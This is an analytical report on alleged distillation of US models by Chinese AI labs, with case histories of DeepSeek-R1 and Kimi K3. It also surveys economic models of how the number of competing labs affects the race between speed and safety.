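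The accused companies have said less in the available reporting. Xian posted as an employee, and his reply concerned only Fable 5. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about the advisory, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters about the June letter. iTiger's *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"* reported in February that Moonshot and MiniMax had issued no formal response. The details of Anthropic's claims about the accounts and traffic are therefore largely uncontested, though failing to answer a reporter by deadline isn't an admission.

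### Distillation's share of Chinese progress

The agencies made the strongest claim about how much distillation matters. According to CyberScoop, they called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. Anthropic's February report says that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion beyond protecting its sales. It supports export controls on chips, and its report argues that without that explanation, rapid Chinese progress would look like proof that the controls had failed.

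EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* says the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Counting exchanges can't measure that role, because a model may learn more from a thousand well-chosen solutions than from a million routine ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged". A developer with no training process of its own for some skill can gain a great deal quickly. Most distillation, however, is the more routine work of processing and refining data the developer already has, and several companies' models can do it.

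Better defences could test whether distillation is the core of Chinese development. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's early figures from October 2026, new safeguards cut the data distillers can harvest by 90% to 99%. If distillation is the core and those figures hold, the developers that relied most on Claude should fall further behind over the following model generations. The test would be clean only if those developers could not switch to another lab's model, which is what Zhipu did.

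## Case histories of followers that caught up, and some that did not

DeepSeek caught up with leading US models in January 2025 and Moonshot did in July 2026, each suddenly enough to move share prices. US officials have accused both of copying. Both also had capable engineers, thousands of chips and a large body of published research to build on. Meta and xAI had many more chips but were still behind in late 2026.

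### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI first offered its o1 reasoning model. R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that lets anyone train other models on R1's outputs, and it showed users R1's full reasoning, whereas OpenAI kept o1's hidden. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

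The reported training cost of roughly $6 million alarmed Washington most, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. The figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. The run would have taken about 57 days on its 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost a further $294,000.

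DeepSeek stated that the V3 figure left out earlier research and trial runs. It also left out salaries and the price of the chips. If the final run took a tenth of DeepSeek's research computing, as OpenAI's final runs did in 2024, the computing for the whole effort would have cost about $56 million. If the share was 23%, as at MiniMax, it would have cost about $24 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers, which it shared with its owner, a hedge fund, had cost about $1.6 billion.

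The $5.6 million is therefore a plausible price for one training run, but people often compared it with US labs' entire budgets. A closer comparison is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that January had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That makes DeepSeek's run several times cheaper rather than hundreds of times. Amodei, who was arguing for export controls, thought this was roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs.

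On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which cut its market value by nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then. Investors feared that labs would need fewer chips, but the big technology companies raised their capital spending in both 2025 and 2026.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to bring some releases forward. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, priced it 63% below o1-mini, and gave free users access. This can't all have been a response to R1, because OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December. The changes in openness are easier to connect to R1. Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models and would have a smaller lead than before. In early February OpenAI began showing a fuller summary of o3-mini's reasoning, and in August it published the weights of two models.

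### How DeepSeek caught up

DeepSeek built on published research. Google developed the transformer, the standard design for language models, and did much of the early work on "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but it announced that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had made the model better, so rivals knew which methods to try.

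DeepSeek's own engineering is well documented. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which need less memory and computation than the usual 16-bit ones. R1-Zero, which was trained without worked examples and nearly matched R1 in mathematics, is further evidence that the team could train a reasoning model itself.

DeepSeek's H800 chips were less advanced than the best US ones, but the company had thousands of them. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first US export rules and sold it to China until the US tightened them in October 2023. Just Security repeats a US official's claim that DeepSeek trained on smuggled Blackwell chips, but that claim dates from February 2026 and concerns a later model.

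Recruitment from US labs was probably a minor cause of DeepSeek's catching up. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. They found in 2025 that more than half had never left China to study or work, while about a quarter had spent time at a US institution.

There is also some evidence of distillation. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. But OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply buy reasoning traces like R1's. Copied answers are more likely to have improved V3's general skills, or the finished R1's style of answering, than to have taught R1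 to reason.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But the outside tester Vals AI ranked K3 second only to Fable 5, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

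K3.1 Pro followed in October. It uses the same pretrained model, but Moonshot used much more computing power in the later stages of training. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, between Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports the same order on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, with 66.4% for Opus 5.5, 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 58.2% for Astra.

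Moonshot gave no training cost for K3. It also disclosed neither the number and type of chips nor the amount of training text, according to an article by Tencent's technology desk on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (*一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*). A rough calculation is still possible, because training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, the main run needed

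6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

An H100 can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 5,000 of them would finish the training run in about three and a half months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $26 million, nearly five times DeepSeek's figure for V3. Both figures leave out failed experiments and later training.

The market reaction hit other Chinese developers hardest. Shares in Zhipu (Z.ai) fell 28% on the day after the unveiling and 20% on the next trading day, a combined loss of 42%, while MiniMax lost 16% on the first day. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 concluded in *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达* that investors now expected any model company's lead to be shorter. Followers also have trouble capturing the returns from their own work when others overtake them.

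The damage to the US labs is harder to measure because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public share price. The market analyst Tony Sycamore put the fall in valuation estimates for the two companies at $314 billion, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). Chinese chip shares rose, with the manufacturer SMIC up by as much as 5.4%. Liu (2026) reports in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* that analysts still expected demand for computing power to grow, whereas investors had feared after R1 that it would fall.

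K3 was cheaper than its US rivals, but Martindale (2026) points out in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* that running it at scale takes a lot of expensive hardware. Moonshot itself suspended new subscriptions when a rush of users strained its computing capacity, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026). A follower that matches a leader's model may still lack the computing capacity to take many of the leader's customers.

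Moonshot's price advantage had narrowed by October. It charged $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI had cut prices sharply in the third quarter, just after K3 came out, but it was also losing ground to Anthropic and might have cut them anyway. Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-Max, within days of K3. Alibaba must have trained most of it beforehand, so K3 could have affected when Alibaba announced the model but hardly the decision to build it.

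### How Moonshot caught up

Labs no longer need secret methods to train a model of K3's size. The article on 华尔街见闻 traces the basic technique to published US work. Nvidia's Megatron-LM showed in 2019 how to split a model's large matrices across chips, and by 2021 Nvidia had run training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips. The hard part is keeping thousands of chips busy and making sure the model learns enough from each operation.

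Moonshot made its own contributions here. In ordinary attention, a model keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) instead keeps a fixed-size summary. For each new token, it looks up what the summary already holds for that kind of token, compares this with the new information and writes in only the difference. It can also let older information fade. The summary loses some detail, so K3 has one layer of full attention for every three KDA layers, which means only about a quarter of the layers need a growing record.

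Moonshot says its changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, which means efficiency rises about 2.8 times a year. Moonshot's gain is about normal for the industry, so neither brilliance nor theft is needed to explain it.

Some of the gain may also not be Moonshot's own. The company's technical report credits architecture, data and training methods together, according to the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (*Kimi K3 发布 47 页技术报告，最有价值的创新点是这些*), and the data could include text from a teacher model. An outside test found that KDA itself helps, at least in smaller models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian company Yandex, reports that mathematics scores rose by about two to six percentage points when KDA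 replaced an older method in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters.

The timing also favours Moonshot. Its chief executive, Zhilin Yang, described K3's architecture and training techniques at an Nvidia conference in March, according to DIGITIMES, three months before Anthropic released Fable 5. Moonshot also did a great deal of reinforcement learning. 雷峰网 reports that it created more than 51 million isolated virtual computers for agents to work in during training and testing. A company that only trained on copied answers would not need these, though Moonshot could have used a rival's model to write some of the tasks.

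Accounts of Moonshot's chips conflict. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", as Stan (2026) reports in *White House*. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the US bars from sale to Chinese firms. The article on 华尔街见闻 instead guesses that Moonshot has thousands of chips comparable to the older H100 generation, but no large installation of the newest systems. The calculation above suggests that a few thousand older chips could have been enough for the main run, so K3's existence doesn't prove the allegation, though it doesn't refute it either.

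Yang's career is an example of know-how moving with people. Before founding Moonshot, Yang earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked on language models at Google and Facebook. This was ordinary training and published research, with no sign that Yang took a lab's secrets.

The main evidence for distillation is Anthropic's account of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. This period overlaps with the end of K3's development and the start of work on K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro is more likely to have benefited from the exchanges, because it differs from K3 only in its later training, where a teacher model's answers are most useful. Moonshot attributes its progress to reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, and both explanations could be true.

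### The dispute over causes

In a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason for Chinese progress, while two unnamed people close to Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The US government wants to restrict Chinese companies, and people close to those companies have a reason to credit their engineers.

The two sides may disagree less about the facts than it seems. Suppose that a follower's model would get these scores:

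| | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineering | 20 | 40 |
| Strong engineering | 40 | 80 |

A follower that both distills and improves its engineering gains 60 points. If it already had strong engineers, distillation added 40 of those points and looks like the main reason for the gain. If it distilled first and improved its engineering later, distillation added only 20. Both accounts are correct, because each input makes the other more valuable. The experiments on small models are consistent with this, since distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

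Distillation can also partly substitute for chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of computing power distil so they can reuse the result of one expensive query many times. With more chips, they could do more of the work themselves. US officials blame both smuggled chips and distillation for Moonshot's progress, but a larger role for one would imply a smaller role for the other.

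By Anthropic's counts, Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did, yet Moonshot took the lead among open-weight developers. If copying were the main cause, the heaviest copiers would probably have the best models. This is only weak evidence against the official's view, because some exchanges are more valuable than others.

A follower that relied on copying should also be weakest where the leaders' models refuse to help, and K3's results on cyberattack tests fit this prediction. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. That beat the previous open-weight best of 24% but was far behind the closed models. In a simulated attack with many steps, K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models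 succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off those closed models' safeguards. Copying may not explain the gap, since Moonshot may simply have trained K3 less on such tasks.

Some people who favour a hard line on distillation claim less than the official does. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, calls it "part of the reason" for rapid Chinese progress. Just Security, which proposes sanctions, accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improves a model. The public evidence supports Alperovitch's claim but does not establish that distillation is the main reason.

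### Followers that stayed behind

Meta had about fifty times as much computing power as Moonshot at the end of 2025, if Moonshot had the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, which is more than the article on 华尔街见闻 suggests. Yet Franzen reports that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro passed Meta's Muse Wonder on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index within two weeks of Muse Wonder's release. K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher.

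Meta had been closer in July 2024, when its Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier and the company had far fewer chips. The comparison is slightly unfair to Meta because its strongest model is Muse Wonder Full, not Muse Wonder. A company with billions of users may also care more about having a cheap model than about getting the highest score.

xAI is a better test, because it had both chips and, by Elon Musk's testimony, some experience of distilling OpenAI's models. In November 2026 Musk said that xAI's forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK. Musk also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, so xAI may not stay behind for long.

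Computing power alone did not give Meta a leading model, and xAI's case suggests that adding some distillation does not guarantee one either. How much xAI copied is unknown, so more distillation might have worked better. Skill at choosing experiments, preparing data and running reinforcement learning probably explains part of the difference. Nobody outside these companies can observe that skill directly, so crediting "engineering" after the fact risks only naming whatever the other causes leave unexplained.

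It is harder to show that a follower can catch up without copying. That would require a company that reached the frontier with no help from a leader's outputs, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot qualifies. Text written by OpenAI's models is now common on the web, and some of it was in R1's pretraining data, so such a company may never appear.

The cases are also a biased sample. DeepSeek and Moonshot are famous because they succeeded, and a developer that copied heavily but failed to catch up would rarely make the news. R1 and K3 show that a follower can come within a few months of the leaders with much less computing power. To estimate how much each cause contributed, researchers would need information on the chips, staff, training data and results of many followers, including those that failed.

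### Borrowing from Chinese models

Prominent US developers have also begun to build products on Chinese open models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that its coding model Composer 2 started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. About a quarter of the computing used to train the finished model went into that base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training.

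Some US companies also distil Chinese models. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was training a model code-named Avocado partly on outputs from Alibaba's Qwen, along with open models from Google and OpenAI. Nvidia was not short of chips, but it built its 2025 Llama-Nemotron models by training versions of Meta's Llama on answers from DeepSeek's R1. It then improved the largest one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek had published. The finished model scored higher than R1 on a test of graduate-level science questions.

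## Economic models of racing and safety with few or many labs

In most economic models, a catastrophe is more likely when several labs compete closely, as they do once followers come within months of the leaders. A lab in these models gains from arriving first, while its rivals share the danger it creates by hurrying. Each lab ignores the part of the danger that falls on others, which is called the hazard externality. Labs that choose their speeds separately therefore race, meaning they develop faster than they would if they decided together. Some models have the opposite result, mainly because they assume a different kind of harm. The probabilities in all of these models illustrate how incentives work and are not forecasts.

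### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the first such models. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, so *e* measures how much the team minds losing to a rival.

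Suppose nobody knows anyone's skill, so all the teams choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it on average, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. Its AI also becomes more dangerous by *ε*, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

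*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The probability of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. With more rivals, a team gains just as much from carelessness but has less to lose, because it is less likely to win. If the teams mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), two teams take full precautions, but five still run a 60% risk of disaster.

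More teams can lower the risk when each team knows its own skill but not its rivals'. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the winner is unlikely to be weak when there are many teams. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five. With *μ* at 1, the risk rises from 56% for two teams to 72% for five. Extra teams therefore help only when skill matters much more than cutting corners, and in those cases the risk is already low.

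### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In that model, safety slows a team down but takes no money. Real labs have to use chips and staff for safety that could otherwise go toward building more capable models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. It holds the industry's total resources fixed and varies the number of firms. With more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the industry moves faster and puts less into safety.

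Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, yet they keep racing. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose four labs are racing with a 40% risk of catastrophe, which would still be 38% if one of them dropped out. Each lab would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and otherwise has a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 60. Racing gives a lab an expected

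0.6 × 0.25 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −31,

while dropping out gives −0.38 × 100 = −38. Each lab prefers to race, although all four would be better off, at zero, if nobody did.

Dziuda also argues, in a UChicago Harris article (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Such a firm would gain from a rule that bound everyone. That could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development, though they might also ask for it because they are worried or because rules would burden smaller rivals more.

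*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with real options theory, a way of valuing the freedom to delay an investment. It identifies a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect a loss. The risk of a very large shared catastrophe is therefore not enough to make firms hold back, contrary to the logic of nuclear deterrence.

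The critical number of firms also matters for chip policy. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they can also reduce the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above that number, extra resources increase the risk. Restricting chips could therefore make development more dangerous in a concentrated industry. Counting today's labs isn't enough to tell which case applies, because the critical number presumably depends on the size of the prize and the danger, and nobody has measured either.

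### How much safety a month of delay must buy

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a month's delay must improve safety before a racing lab will accept it. The model covers a takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A smaller share delays the finish and gives safety research more time to accumulate.

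The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the hazard added up over the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The value of a month, *V*, is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers *H*. If the probability is 75% and *V* is 0.083, one more month of delay lowers the probability to about 73%.

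| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of labs | 3 |
| *r* | Value a lab loses by receiving its payoff a month later | 0.25% a month |
| Π | Commercial prize for the lab that comes to lead the market | 3*B* |
| *B* | What each lab is worth at the end without the prize | – |
| *π* | Prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + *NB*) | 0.5 |
| *κ* | How much a head start matters; each month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^*κ* | 0.075 |

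Suppose all the labs are moving at the same speed, and one considers speeding up enough to finish a month earlier. Strictly, the calculation applies to a small change, with every amount expressed per month saved.

The lab first considers the danger of speeding up. Gan assumes each lab's work carries 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so the extra speed raises the cumulative hazard by *V*/*N*. A catastrophe would wipe out every lab, so the lab's own stake falls in expected value by the fraction *V*/*N*.

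Against that, the lab receives its payoff sooner, which is worth *r*. Its chance of winning the prize also rises. That chance starts at 1/*N*, and a month's head start raises it by

*κ* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*) = *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*².

The prize is worth Π, and the lab's whole expected stake is Π/*N* + *B*. As a fraction of that stake, the better odds are worth

*κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*² × Π/(Π/*N* + *B*) = *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

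The lab stops speeding up when the danger it counts equals its gains:

*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

Multiplying by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The right-hand side is the lab's hurdle, the reduction in hazard it requires to accept another month of delay. With three labs, *Nr* is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, and the contest for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. The hurdle is 8.25%, or about 8.3%, a month.

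If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, they would all finish together, so going faster would not improve any lab's odds, and they would jointly take the whole hazard into account. They would accept delay if *V* was at least *r*, or 0.25% a month. When the labs race, this hurdle is 33 times as high. The two hurdles differ by 8 percentage points. The hazard externality accounts for (*N* − 1)*r*, or 0.5 points, and the contest accounts for the other 7.5.

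### Two, three and four labs

| Arrangement | Hurdle, per month | Research share of computing | Takeoff period, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The hurdles for two and four labs use different values of *π*, because each lab adds its own *B* to the industry's total value. With the prize fixed at 3*B*, *π* is 3/5 for two labs and 3/7 for four. The hurdle is therefore 0.5% + 0.075 × 1 × 0.6 = 5.0% for two labs and 1% + 0.075 × 3 × 3/7 = 10.6% for four. A fifth lab changes nothing further, because Gan reserves 5% of computing for safety and four labs already put all the rest into research, leaving nothing for customers.

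Much of the effect on each lab's speed comes from the assumption that the labs divide a fixed hazard among themselves. A fourth lab then adds no danger of its own at a given speed but lowers the share that each lab counts from a third to a quarter. Gan also tries the alternative, in which every lab brings as much hazard as each of the original three. The hurdle then becomes

3*r* + 3*κ*(1 − 1/*N*)*π*,

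which is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% again for five. Beyond three labs, each new rival makes the others slightly slower, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the industry has to lose.

In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, total danger still rises with the number of labs, because each new lab is another possible source of catastrophe. This version of the model probably describes a new entrant better, since a lab that trains its own frontier model can also lose control of it. The case for fewer labs then depends more on how many labs could cause a catastrophe than on how hard each one races.

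### How much of the race comes from the contest

Gan had no measurements from which to estimate *κ*, so the paper assumes that three racing labs put 50% of their computing into research and chooses the *κ* that makes this share an equilibrium. The 50% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At that share, the model's value of a month is 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality supply only 0.75%, so the contest has to supply the rest. As Gan acknowledges, the contest's 94% share of the gap between the hurdles therefore follows largely from the assumed 50%. The calculation does show that discounting and the hazard externality could not sustain so fast a race by themselves in this model.

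The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's 6%. If the labs first count all the hazard from their own research, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes 39% of the original gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. Both causes have large effects because they multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard in effect triples the weight of every reason to hurry, including the prize.

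The contest matters less when the takeoff is less dangerous. The 75% risk comes from the same AI Futures Project scenario. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. Below a risk of about 12%, no value of *κ* fits the assumed 50% research share, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push the labs above that share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5% to 10%, but these weren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff, so the right figure for the model could be higher.

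The fitted *κ* implies that a lab one year ahead of a rival has about 2.5 times the rival's odds of leading the market. OpenAI was clearly ahead in 2023 but lost half its share of business use in under two years, which suggests a head start may improve the odds by less than that. A lead during a takeoff could last longer, though. If *κ* were half as large, perhaps because copying shortened leads, three labs would put 8% of their computing into research and face a 49% risk. If it were twice as large, they would put in 95%, the limit, and face an 81% risk.

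Labs in the model also respond to extra safety work by going faster. When Gan requires every lab to put 25% of its computing into safety instead of 5%, the labs raise their research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. A common rule on speed with the same safety share lowers the risk to 4%. These figures leave out customer revenue, which gives real labs a reason to use computing for something other than research. They also count only what the labs stand to gain or lose. A government would have to add the public's losses in a catastrophe and the public's benefits from earlier AI.

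### What rivals do when one lab slows down

According to UChicago Harris's account of a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three labs cuts its research share almost to zero, as the common rule would require, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that binds all three. Whether rivals slow down or speed up depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. Starting from equal speeds, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and by speeding up if it is smaller. That threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four, so one lab's restraint is more likely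 to encourage its rivals to speed up when there are more labs.

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed for the whole takeoff, so the labs can't reward or punish each other along the way. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change speed at every date. A disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. According to Gan's summary, the firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Faster safety research doesn't necessarily end the race, because racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

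Firms that can react to each other may hold back without government intervention, at least when there are only two of them, the danger is large, and each can see what the other is doing.

### When two rivals are the worst case

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that adding competitors beyond two makes development safer. He assumes that each developer chooses how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but if even one developer goes past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

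A developer with tighter restrictions than some rival can loosen them without adding any danger, because the rival has already set the level of risk. All the developers therefore end up equally loose. The remaining question is whether one of them wants to go further. Relative to the loss at stake, the incentive to do so is proportional to

*α* × (*N* − 1)/*N*² × *v*/(1 + *v*/*N*),

where *α* measures how decisive a stronger product is and *v* is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, for the developer that cares most about winning. With *α* at 1 and *v* at 0.5, the result is 0.100 for two developers, 0.095 for three and 0.073 for five. A single developer has no one to beat, so its incentive is zero.

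Polborn's result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because the two models make different assumptions about when a lab suffers for its own carelessness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team suffers only if it wins, which becomes less likely as the field grows. In Polborn's, a developer that goes beyond its rivals raises the risk for everyone and suffers the consequences whoever would have won. Extra rivals therefore make it less likely that a slightly stronger product decides the contest, without reducing the harm a developer expects from its own recklessness.

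This offers only limited reassurance about frontier AI, because Polborn assumes that all developers face the same unknown limit. If each lab's model could fail in its own way, more labs would also mean more chances of failure. When a small advantage is nearly certain to decide the contest, every developer drops all restrictions, however little it values winning.

### Competition among the labs' customers

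Competition can raise safety spending when a model's mistakes harm the businesses that use it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one provider that sells a language model to several competing firms. For example, travel agencies might use it in a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations, which damages the agencies' reputations or leads to fines. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then choose how much safety training to add themselves, and compete for travellers.

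An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The agency counts those sales as a gain, although they are mostly a loss to other agencies, so the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. In Tsoy's formulas, the benefit that an agency sees in lower costs exceeds the benefit to the industry by a factor of

(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*),

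where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With *γ* at 0.5, the factor is 1.33 for two agencies and 2.33 for five. The wish to take business from rivals makes labs hurry in Gan's model, but it makes travel agencies more careful. Each agency's own spending still falls as more agencies enter, because each has fewer sales to protect.

The provider may spend too little on safety because it pays for the work before negotiating fees, and the fees recover only part of what the work saves its customers. If $1 million of safety training would save customers $2 million but raise the provider's fees by only $800,000, the provider won't do it. The provider has more reason to invest when it has more customers, because one improvement serves them all.

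Fiercer competition among a fixed number of customers doesn't generally have that effect. When the provider charges by the token, as Anthropic does for most of its sales, it spends less on safety as the customers' services become more alike. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and rival providers, so the model doesn't directly determine how many frontier labs would be best.

### Releasing too early or waiting too long

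In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two rival labs that each choose whether to release a model now or test it first and release it later. Release reveals whether the model is safe. If it is not, the lab pays for part of the harm and withdraws the model. A lab that releases a safe model first keeps more than half of the market when its rival follows.

In this example, serving the whole market for one period with a safe model earns a profit of 1, and both periods have equal weight. Each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe model serving the whole market costs its lab 4.5. The expected first-period payoff from releasing now is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1. If testing would find any flaw, the two labs maximize their combined payoff by waiting.

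Releasing early also gives a lab a larger market share later if both models turn out to be safe. Suppose the probability that both are safe is 72%. If the early lab would keep 70% of the market, 20 points more than an equal split, its head start is worth 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144. That exceeds the first-period loss of 0.1, so each lab releases early whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call this result a race to the bottom. If the early lab would keep 60% of the market, its head start is worth 0.072, and a lab releases early only if it expects its rival to do the same, since they would then split the loss. If the early lab would keep 55%, both labs wait.

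Greater similarity between the models makes the race more likely. If one model is safe, the other probably is too, so a lab expects to face a strong competitor if it waits and has more reason to release its model first. Labs that learn from the same research, or copy each other, may therefore have more reason to release early.

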